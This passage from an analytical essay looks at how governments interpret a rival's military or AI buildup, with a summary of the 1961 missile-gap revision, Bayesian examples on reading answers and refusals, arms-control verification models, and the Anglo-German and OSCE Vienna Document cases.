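The agencies cut that figure to between 10 and 25 launchers on 21 September 1961, in an estimate titled *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They had positively identified missile complexes in the field for the first time and could compare them with launch sites on the test ranges. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes were in places the agencies had not suspected. The same evidence supported their older figure for medium-range missiles of 250 to 300 launchers, mostly aimed at Europe.

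Finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search has covered enough ground. The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union had scattered 12 finished complexes at random across that territory. If photographs covered a tenth of it, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9^12, or about 28%, so an empty search would prove little. If photographs covered half, the chance would be 0.5^12, or about 1 in 4,000.

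The Air Force's intelligence chief saw the same evidence and disagreed. He believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in the middle of 1961 and would have about 250 two years later. He took the early missile's good test results as a sign that the Soviet Union must have deployed it in substantial numbers. His colleagues thought the missile was too cumbersome, and that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to field only a few while they developed a better one. The Air Force stood to gain from a larger American missile force, though that does not prove he was insincere.

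The September estimate left the agencies' view of Soviet intentions almost unchanged. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practical, and they expected 75 to 125 by the middle of 1963. Their view was reasonable, since the Soviet Union did build many hundreds of ICBMs later in the decade. The photographs had corrected the agencies' count of launchers, but the low count could mean either that Soviet leaders were waiting to build more or that they had chosen to build few.

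The correction came from American intelligence collection. The CIA credited clandestine, communications and photographic intelligence with closing the information gap in late 1961. A Soviet explanation would probably have made the error worse, because Khrushchev wanted Washington to believe the higher number. A state that asks about a rival's AI programme should therefore prepare for an answer that exaggerates it. A government with a weak programme may prefer to look strong, and a company seeking state funds may be willing to support the exaggeration.

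### Does seeing the rival's point of view help?

Butterfield blamed such conflicts partly on each side's inability to feel the other's fear, which suggests that officials should try to imagine the situation as the other side sees it. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this kind of perspective-taking in paired survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States, in which each country's respondents considered the other. They found security dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Perspective-taking changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation.

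The effect depended on what respondents already believed. Someone who thinks the rival is hostile may imagine its point of view and find only hostility, while someone who suspects it is frightened may find a reason for restraint. Imagining the rival's point of view might also convince a person that the rival fears them and will therefore strike first. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, likewise warns that using perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperception carries risks.

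Other results are more encouraging. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* found, across three survey waves with 6,292 respondents, that asking people to imagine themselves in another state's position modestly raised support for cooperating with China or India on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation. The effect came entirely from people with weak party loyalties. *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a 2025 preprint that has not passed peer review, used existing data from China and the United States and found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation in the South China Sea. Its disagreement with Kertzer, Brutger and Quek remains unresolved. One possible explanation for the split is that people have something to gain from seeing the other side's view when the issue is an agreement on a shared problem, but in a military confrontation they are mostly reminded of what they could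 lose.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested more specific reminders in parallel experiments in the two countries, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None readily reduced the sense of threat. Jervis's argument about distinguishable weapons could still be right, since a sentence in a survey is much weaker than years of watching a rival buy only defensive equipment. But the result suggests a government cannot count on calming a foreign public by pointing out that its new systems are defensive.

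Experiments on the public are a better guide to how officials decide than critics often assume. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that scholars overstate the difference in how the two groups decide. Many of the gaps in their attitudes came from who the elites were, such as their demographic make-up, and had little to do with expertise. In one experiment, members of the Israeli parliament also differed widely in how far they believed the same costly signal, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did.

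Surveys of individuals don't show how officials judge a rival when they confer. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information. A reassuring reply could therefore have less effect on a committee than on any of its members alone, especially if the committee has already formed a view.

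Officials may also not say what they think. Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. Views on China varied more than talk of a rigid consensus implies, but about a quarter of the survey respondents reported professional pressure to sound more hawkish. Many feared that colleagues would think them naive or compromised. If an analyst who finds a Chinese explanation plausible keeps quiet, the minister hears a more alarming assessment than the staff believe.

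### Simulations of AI breakthroughs

Archives on how governments have interpreted one another's AI programmes will probably stay closed for decades, so researchers use games. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president. The players first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work, though the players' definitions varied. They later learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

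The players had to judge whether the claimed timelines were technically believable, and they wanted the government to be able to make such judgements quickly. Their advice also depended on what they thought AGI would do. Players who expected whoever got there first to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed normal government procedure. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. A government that believes in a decisive lead sees more to lose by conciliating an expansionist rival, which lowers the threshold for confrontation described earlier.

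Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are more likely to miscalculate. She suggests that faster development could therefore improve stability. The missile gap supports her point about ambiguity, since alarm grew while the tests were public but the number of missiles was unknown. It gives less support to her point about speed, because satellites and spies ended the uncertainty without anyone having to build missiles faster.

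Six runs of a game cannot show how likely a real government is to choose confrontation. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, which the final choice alone does not reveal. Two Moonshots is useful because it shows which facts players asked about and which assumptions divided them. To measure the effect of information, designers have to vary it between otherwise similar games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies did this in the 2023 crisis games described in *Algorithmic Stability*, which gave experienced national security players different levels of knowledge about a rival's military AI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says that it has run hundreds of simulations, but in any number of runs, players would still know that no one will die if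 they are wrong.

### One answer, two readers

A government that asks a rival to explain a buildup should expect its own leader and analysts to read the reply differently. In an invented example, a leader and an analyst both start at even odds that a large computing site is mainly military. The rival's president assures the leader in person that the site is used for weather forecasting, and the rival's ministry then sends a year of power records. The leader never opens the records, but judges the assurance four times as likely if the site is civilian as if it is military, so the leader's estimate that it is military falls to 20%. The analyst gives the assurance no weight, because a state hiding a military site would say the same thing, but judges the pattern in the records three times as likely at a military site as at a civilian one, so the analyst's estimate rises to 75%. Someone who accepted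 both judgements would arrive at about 43%.

If the threshold for confrontation is 50%, the leader would now conciliate, while the analyst would advise confrontation. The leader's view may well prevail. Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016) in an interview that leaders' intuition sometimes affects them more than intelligence reports do.

The asking government can reduce this risk by having its leader and analysts each write down, before it sends the request, which replies would change their estimates and by how much. At that point, neither has an answer to defend. They can also request records that the analysts know how to check, and the leader can read the analysts' assessment before meeting the rival again. The rival has a similar problem when it drafts the reply, because an assurance that persuades a president may not persuade the agencies, which will still be counting chips after the president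 leaves office.

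## When does a rival's answer, or its refusal to answer, carry information?

A state that plans to attack and a state with nothing to hide will both say that a new computing site is civilian, so that answer gives a rival no evidence either way. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still inform a listener whose interests partly overlap with the speaker's, although the speaker becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. Two navies in a narrow strait can believe each other's announced courses because both want to avoid a collision, but a government preparing a surprise attack has no such reason to tell the truth.

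### What makes an answer informative

An answer is worth more if later evidence could show it to be false. Suppose the rival's foreign ministry replies that the site runs weather forecasts four times a day. Its power use should then rise and fall four times a day, and the asking government's satellites may be able to see the heat. With invented numbers, let the chance that the site is secretly military be 30% at the outset. Suppose the heat would fit the declared pattern at 90% of honest weather centres but at only 30% of disguised military sites. If it fits, the probability that the site is military becomes:

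(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.72 = 12.5%

If the satellite pictures do not fit the declared schedule, the probability rises to 75%. The satellites could have taken the same pictures without the schedule, but the analysts would not have known what pattern to look for. A reply such as "routine scientific work" would have fitted any picture.

An answer can also persuade because a liar would have to give up a lot to make it. The ministry might offer foreign meteorologists half of the machines' time for a year. A military programme would lose half the computing it built the site to do, which is a greater sacrifice than the capacity a weather service would give up. Like the scrapped missiles in Kydd's theory, the offer would be a costly signal.

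Other answers are easy to give but commit the speaker to something outsiders can observe later. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished sunk costs, which a leader bears immediately, from tied hands, where the leader suffers only for breaking a commitment. A public promise never to put more than 50,000 chips in the building ties the government's hands, because every state that heard the promise would see a third hall being built. This works badly against a government that cares little for its reputation, or one that expects to have won by the time anyone notices the breach.

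### Why silence can be bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot lie, because the buyer can check whatever he reports. The buyer can also tell when he has withheld something. Milgrom proved that the salesman will then disclose everything that matters to the buyer, because the buyer would assume the worst about anything left out. Milgrom credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

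Suppose a site might devote 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its computing to military work, that all five are equally likely, and that its government can either prove the true figure or say nothing. If no government ever proved its figure, a rival would assume the average, 50%. Governments at 0 or 25% would look better by proving their figures, so they do. The average among the remaining three is 75%, so a government at 50% also gains by proving its figure. That raises the average among the silent to 87.5%, so a government at 75% does the same. Only a government at 100% gains nothing from disclosure, so the rival can infer from silence that the site is wholly military.

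Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. Likewise, a government that shows visitors three clearly civilian halls out of twenty gives them little reassurance about the other seventeen.

This result weakens when innocent states also have secrets to protect. In the example, suppose that proving the figure would expose unrelated military or commercial information, and that a government dislikes this exposure as much as it would dislike adding 70 percentage points to its rival's estimate. A government with a wholly civilian site could lower the estimate from 50 percent to 0, but that 50-point reduction would not make up for the exposure. It therefore stays silent like every other government, and the rival learns nothing from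 its silence.

An innocent state may also have nothing conclusive to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear result. A seller who knows his product is poor can stay silent and pass for a seller whose test was inconclusive, so the buyer no longer treats silence as proof of low quality. Similarly, an operator that routinely deletes its logs might be unable to prove what its chips were doing last spring. Treating silence as bad news also requires the listener to know which way the speaker would like to mislead. Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was, so an American who assumed the worst about his silences would have believed in an even larger missile gap.

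### How much should a refusal count?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hiding a violation, and it asks to inspect the suspected site. Violators refuse such requests 95% of the time. If innocent states refuse 60% of the time because they too have secrets, then after a refusal the probability of a violation is:

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.285 ÷ 0.705 ≈ 40%

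If innocent states refuse only 10% of the time, it is:

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.285 ÷ 0.355 ≈ 80%

The same formula gives the probability if the rival agrees to the inspection, before any inspector has arrived:

| | Innocent states refuse 60% of the time | Innocent states refuse 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rival refuses | 40% | 80% |
| Rival agrees | 5% | 2% |

When innocent states often refuse, consent therefore moves the estimate much further than refusal does. A government that would dismiss the rival's consent as a trick must believe that violators often consent, so it has less reason to treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. Suppose violators were so confident of their hiding places that they refused only 50% of the time, while innocent states still refused 60% of the time. A refusal would then lower the estimate slightly, to 26%.

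It is hard to estimate how often innocent states refuse. In February 2022 Russia left unanswered a Ukrainian request to explain its troop movements and then invaded, but one guilty state's silence is no guide to how often innocent states refuse. A government could start by asking whether it would admit the rival's inspectors to a comparable site of its own. If Washington would turn Chinese inspectors away from an American laboratory's largest data centre, it can't assume that an innocent China would refuse only 10% of the time. The asking government can also lower the rate by asking for less intrusive access. More innocent states will agree to a count of chips than to a search of the code running on them, so refusing the count is stronger evidence of guilt.

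### The transparency-security trade-off

Weisiger (2024) writes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that negotiators face the technical problem of proving compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off, because access good enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that a rival can exploit. They regard it as the main obstacle to arms control and use a model to show when it rules out a deal.

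The model has a monitoring state and an arming state, which repeatedly divide something they both value, such as territory or influence. The arming state wants new weapons because they would let it demand a larger share, and the monitoring state wants to prevent that shift. Both would like to avoid the expense of arming and the losses from fighting.

In each period the monitoring state can either offer a division of what is in dispute or take a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or a buildup of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept. After accepting, the arming state can still pay to arm in secret, though the attempt may fail. The monitoring state may detect the attempt at the start of the next period, and is more likely to if the arming state has allowed monitoring. Without a deal, the arming state doesn't allow monitoring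 and arms whenever it can.

A deal has to deter secret arming. Leaving aside the lower value that both states put on later benefits, this transparency requirement is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the total the deal saves the two states, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the arming state gains from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to get them. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, either because the monitoring state detects the attempt or because the weapons appear. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain.

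With the invented values λ = 0.2, S = 5, G = 20 and k = 1, the requirement becomes 1 + 4τ ≥ 3, so monitoring must catch at least half of unfinished attempts. If secret arming were slightly faster (λ = 0.25) and the other values stayed the same, monitoring would have to catch 73%. The two states can make a deal without inspectors if satellites and spies already catch enough attempts; otherwise, the arming state has to provide access.

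The monitoring state must also not learn so much from its access that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Suppose everything the two states can divide over time is worth 100, and the arming state could get 33 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal can then last only if the monitoring state could get no more than about 67 by exploiting what it has seen. If an attack would be worth 37 to the monitoring state without any monitoring, plus 5 for every ten percentage points of detection, its value would reach 67 at 60% detection. Deterring the arming state takes 50% detection, so any level of access that gives between 50 and 60% will satisfy both sides.

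If each ten points of detection instead adds 7.5 to the value of an attack, because inspectors see more secrets on the way to the evidence, the limit falls to 40%. No level of access is then both safe for the arming state and enough to deter it from cheating. Negotiating over the number of visits won't solve this, but an inspection method that revealed fewer secrets for the same detection would.

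Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however much the arming state would gain by cheating, because that state could grant as much access as the monitoring state wanted at no risk to itself. Coe and Vaynman therefore attribute the failure to the monitoring state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit what it learns. In an online appendix, they show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

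The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this account. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear soon about any new one. The great powers limited large warships without providing for inspections. They also discussed limits on air forces, but a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and nobody could check for this from outside. Inspectors had managed it in Germany after the First World War, and France insisted on similar inspections in any deal on air or ground forces. Britain resisted them for fear of what they would reveal, and American officials also thought the United States would lose more from them than it gained.

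Coe and Vaynman also argue that the trade-off explains why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had given up its banned weapons, and why American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign that it still had them. They observe that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But that figure measures only the size of those races, and other disputes might have kept them going even if inspection had been perfectly safe.

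In theory, how strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on the state that refuses. In a country with a free press and privately owned data centres, foreigners already know a good deal, and inspectors would learn little beyond what they came for. In a closed country where the army owns the site, the same visit might reveal corruption, shortages or dissent in the ranks. An innocent closed state will therefore refuse more often than an innocent open one, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a violation. A closed state may also be more likely to cheat, but that belongs in the rival government's estimate of the chance of a violation before it makes the request.

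A violator can also cite security as its reason for refusing, so that claim alone is weak evidence of compliance. A counter-offer is better evidence. A state that only wants to protect unrelated secrets has reason to suggest another way of settling the question, such as sharing power records or allowing a visit to one data hall, whereas a violator will tend to suggest things that could not expose the violation. The asking government should judge a counter-offer by whether a violator could have made it without risking exposure.

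### Why the technology matters

Some weapons are much easier to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two properties. Military-civilian distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. When it is low, a state must watch more closely to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, an inspector checking one item is likely to see others. In the model above, low distinguishability means a deal requires more access, and high integration makes each bit of access more dangerous.

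| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970. | States can agree if they rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors. Examples: warships and aircraft. |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology. | A "dead zone" in which checking is both necessary and dangerous. Examples: anti-satellite weapons and cyber weapons. |

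In nuclear technology, one of the two properties makes verification harder and the other makes it easier. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so outsiders need to get inside. But the plant is separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so inspectors learn almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they accepted inspections anyway, partly because these would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

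Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time, for 29 cases in all. Five fell in the dead zone, and the only arms control agreement on any of those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. They coded the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that in several, such as early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons not to agree.

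Their best evidence comes from 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over two technologies. In June they signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, but their talks on anti-satellite weapons were already stalling. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet side wanted any ban to include the American Space Shuttle. American negotiators insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check. General hostility between the superpowers cannot explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed, though differences in what each side hoped to gain from the weapons might.

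A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had also changed. Soviet space rockets and military missiles had once shared boosters and launch pads, but by the late 1960s the army was putting its missiles in silos. The satellites and the missiles changed in the same years, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the dead zone, though that depends on how much of it outsiders can see.

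### Weak states and leaders in a race

A state may refuse inspection to hide how few weapons it has. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Locarno treaty, and British ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little the guarantee was worth. France could have mistaken Britain's resistance to inspection for a sign of secret rearmament.

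A state with weak defences can deter an attack by keeping its rival uncertain about them. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the defences are strong. If it attacks, it will gain 10 if they are weak and lose 15 if they are strong. Its expected loss is 2.5, so it does not attack. If an inspection showed that the defences were weak, the rival would be certain to gain 10 by attacking.

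Strong states often stay quiet about their strength, although by Milgrom's logic they should prove it, which would expose those that stay silent as weak. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may hide a military advantage to keep its opponent from taking countermeasures. Weaker states can then stay silent without revealing their weakness. A lagging AI programme might benefit in the same way if the leading one kept its best systems secret.

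A state that leads a race has a further reason to say little. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. Daley thinks both might want such warnings if they expected development to continue, doubted that a small lead would last, and feared the cost of an emergency response to a surprise. But if a large lead could become permanent, the leader would have no incentive to take part, because warnings would help the laggard catch up.

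Suppose a leader values permanent superiority at 100 and thinks that giving warning would cut the chance of achieving it from 30% to 20%, an expected loss of 10. If warning also brought a gain of 4 by preventing a panicked response, the leader would stay silent. If the leader thought permanent superiority unlikely, and warning cut the chance only from 5% to 4%, the expected loss would be 1, less than the gain, and the leader would give the warning. Silence from a state that reasons this way could be evidence that it believes it is ahead and that the lead will last, even if it is not violating anything. A state's enthusiasm for transparency doesn't prove good intentions either, since a state that is behind has selfish reasons to want its rival's plans in the open.

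### Does transparency calm rivals or alarm them?

In *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), Dan Lindley argued that international bodies can reduce unfounded fears by giving adversaries better information. He studied the great-power meetings of nineteenth-century Europe and United Nations peacekeeping missions, including those in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. Namibia provides an example. In November 1989, days before the elections that led to independence, South Africa's foreign minister announced that intercepted messages showed guerrillas massing across the Angolan border. The United Nations mission established that the messages were fake, South Africa accepted this, and the elections went ahead.

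Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord were more pessimistic in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), finding that transparency often made crises worse, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*. They examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, in which neither side wanted war. Four led to war anyway, although the effect of transparency on the First World War was unclear. In 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's noisy politics through press reports that focused on the most belligerent statements. The reports reinforced what he already believed about Israeli intentions, and he thought he could safely prolong the crisis. When Britain and France quarrelled over the Upper Nile in 1898, newspapers in both countries emphasized threats over conciliatory remarks, while officials kept talking in secret.

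A large volume of contradictory information can mislead anyone who reads it selectively. Suppose a foreign press prints 20 hostile statements and 20 friendly ones. Each hostile statement is 1.1 times as likely if the country wants war as if it wants peace, and the reverse is true of each friendly one. If the statements are independent, they cancel out, and a reader who starts at even odds should stay there. A reader who counts only the hostile ones multiplies the odds of war by 1.1^20, or about 6.7, and becomes 87% sure that the country wants war.

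Neither body of evidence settles the matter. Finel and Lord studied crises, so they left out any dispute that transparency had kept from becoming one. Lindley's sample is biased in roughly the opposite direction, because peacekeeping missions usually need the consent of the parties, and governments that consent may already want to end the conflict. The two sides also define transparency differently. Comor (2002), in a review of *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*, quotes Finel and Lord's definition, which covers any information about a government's preferences, intentions and capabilities that reaches the public or other outsiders. This includes both an angry speech in parliament and an inspector's report. Their best examples concern speeches and newspapers, while Lindley's concern observers with a specific claim to check. Both could therefore be right, and a transparency demand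 that produces a checkable answer is closer to what Lindley studied. Lord herself has written that transparency is on balance good for international politics, though unlikely to be an easy route to peace.

Accurate information can also do harm. In a later book, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, Lord warns that it may reveal a weak state's vulnerability and encourage a stronger one to attack. The new count that corrected the missile gap in September 1961 relieved American officials, but the correction also had some of this harmful effect. A month later the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced how far ahead the United States was, and Khrushchev could no longer bluff. The next year he sent missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about his reasons, but many think one was to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

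## What have requests to explain a buildup achieved?

### Britain's questions about German battleships, 1908–1912

Germany published its naval plans, and a law of 1908 provided for four large warships a year until 1911. The British Admiralty therefore knew how many ships were coming, but not how fast Germany would build them. The ships were dreadnoughts, whose uniform heavy guns had made older battleships obsolete and wiped out much of Britain's lead. In late 1908 British officials learned that German yards had received contracts for two ships before the Reichstag had voted the money. They also suspected that the arms firm Krupp was adding capacity to make guns and turrets. Those parts took longest to build, so a stockpile of them would let Germany finish its ships early. In March 1909 ministers warned the House of Commons that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts in 1912.

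No treaty gave Britain a right to ask whether Germany was speeding up its dreadnought building, so Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, asked through ordinary diplomacy. The German ambassador, Count Metternich, replied that Germany was not speeding up and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. He said it had placed the early contracts to stop shipbuilders from combining to raise prices. Grey told the Commons on 29 March that he took this as a statement of intention, not a binding promise. He suggested that the two admiralties exchange information on their shipbuilding from time to time and let each other's naval attachés, officers posted to the embassies, see how far the work had progressed. Germany did not take up the offer.

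Metternich's figure was right, as Germany had exactly 13 dreadnoughts in service at the end of 1912. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger British programme in cabinet, wrote in *The World Crisis* (1923) that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts, and that Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, had said nothing untrue about major construction. But Germany would have given the same answer in 1909 if it had been secretly building faster. Parliament approved four ships and made provision for four more, which the government decided in July to build, also citing Austrian and Italian plans.

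Attaché visits to shipyards would have helped, because an officer can see whether workers have laid a keel. But they would not have revealed guns waiting in Krupp's works at Essen.

Britain proposed the exchange again in August 1910, and Germany accepted it in principle, but the two governments argued over terms. Germany wanted both sides to hand over their figures at the same time, because Britain based its shipbuilding on Germany's and could otherwise use a German declaration to decide how many ships to add. A crisis over Morocco interrupted the talks in the summer of 1911. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, the German government wanted a promise of British neutrality in a continental war. Britain would not give one, Germany passed another naval law, and the exchange never began.

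Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, was still pressing for something similar in May 1914. He suggested to his colleagues that Britain and Germany stop keeping the numbers and general features of their ships secret and let attachés visit the dockyards on equal terms. He noted that the British Admiralty had itself introduced the secrecy a few years earlier, and that Germany had proved better at maintaining it.

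A working exchange of information might have corrected the British count of German dreadnoughts and perhaps saved Britain the cost of a few ships. It would have done less to ease Grey's larger worry about a superior German fleet, because thirteen dreadnoughts, even if honestly declared, were still a step towards that fleet.

### A written right to ask

European states later agreed on a procedure for such questions. It first appeared in the Vienna Document of 1990, a politically binding agreement among the states that now form the OSCE. Earlier arrangements had centred on announcing exercises and exchanging observers, according to *Reducing military risks through OSCE instruments*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

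Chapter III sets the OSCE's 48-hour deadlines for answering a request and for convening a meeting. Under the text reproduced in OSCE (2005), the requesting state gives the cause of its concern and, as far as it can, the type and location of the activity. The reply must answer the questions and include any other information that would dispel the concern. The OSCE's chair presides over any meeting, and either side may bring in other interested states. The dispute can then go to all members in a joint session of the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE's political and military bodies. That session may recommend ways to halt the activity, but the OSCE decides by consensus, so the state carrying out the activity can block any recommendation.

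Chapter III covers military activities that are "unusual and unscheduled", militarily significant and outside the forces' normal locations, but it doesn't define these terms or set numerical thresholds. A separate chapter requires states to announce exercises 42 days ahead if they involve at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. If commanders call an exercise without warning their own troops, the state need only announce it when it starts.

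### Ukraine asks Russia, 2014 and 2021

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and then gathered troops near the rest of Ukraine. On 28 March the United States asked Russia for the purpose and expected length of these activities, the strength of the forces and the units they came from, according to *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine* (Baer, 2014). Russia declined to meet the Americans until they produced objective data showing that its forces exceeded the notification limits. Its foreign ministry, quoted in Interfax's *Daily activities by Russian troops on their national territory pose no threat*, added that foreign inspections and observation flights in March had "convincingly confirmed" that nothing unusual was happening.

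Ukraine had carried out some of those inspections and interpreted them differently. On 18–21 March, its inspectors in the Belgorod and Kursk regions saw three battalions in the field from airborne divisions based in Tula, Ryazan and Pskov. According to the Delegation of Ukraine to the OSCE's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 55-th joint FSC-PC plenary* (2014), these troops normally train far from the Ukrainian border. Russia considered whether the forces exceeded a numerical threshold, whereas Ukraine wanted to know why elite paratroopers were exercising on unfamiliar ground next to its territory. Three battalions fall well short of 9,000 troops, so both readings could be accurate.

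Ukraine sent a further request on 24 April, asking for the purpose, place and end date of the exercises and the number and type of troops, and inviting Russia to host a visit. Russia replied within the 48 hours allowed that the activities were too small to require notification and needed no clarification, and it refused the visit. Only the United States, Canada and Estonia joined Ukraine at the meeting on 28 April, according to the Delegation of Ukraine to the OSCE's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 56-th joint FSC-PC plenary* (2014). Russia did not attend that meeting or the joint session two days later.

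Meanwhile, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had publicly announced exercises linked to the tension in Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2014). The Ukrainian foreign ministry pointed out that an exercise held in response to events across the border could hardly have been scheduled. Ukraine therefore learned more about the purpose of the troops from Shoigu's announcement than from Russia's formal reply.

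The next large buildup came in the spring of 2021. Ukraine requested an explanation on 7 April, and Russia replied two days later that it was not conducting any significant activity that it had to report. Thirty-nine states attended consultations on 10 April, but Russia stayed away because it saw "no reason for the implementation of procedures" (quoted in the UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*). Ukraine counted 110,000 Russian troops near the border and in Crimea. The US Mission to the OSCE found it hard to believe that the exercises fell below the reporting thresholds, and argued that even if they did, states could ask about unusual activities of any size. Lukashevich (2021), in *On the deteriorating situation in Ukraine*, gave Russia's view that Ukraine was preparing for an offensive in the Donbas and drawing attention to neighbouring states to hide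 it.

Later that month Russia announced that some of the troops would withdraw. Ukraine's ambassador, Tsymbaliuk (2021), told the Permanent Council that nobody had yet explained why the troops had come.

### February 2022, and what Belarus did differently

On 11 February 2022, Ukraine made its last request before the full-scale invasion. Its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, wanted the objectives, exact locations and end dates of Russia's activities, along with the units and equipment involved. Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up* reported his announcement, after the deadline passed, that Russia had failed to respond. Russia did reply, as Canada's delegate confirmed by complaining that the reply made no attempt to address the concerns. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that it could have ignored the request because of its wording on Crimea, but had replied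 that there was no "unusual" activity near Ukraine and so no grounds for using the procedure. It accused Ukraine of massing its own forces and shelling civilians in the Donbas.

On 14 February Russia repeated its position in a second note and objected in advance to any decision the meetings might take. According to TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*, the Russian delegation described the exercises as routine and scheduled. Russia was absent again from the joint session of 18 February. By then, Ukraine put the Russian forces at between 126,500 and 150,000 troops, according to the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022).

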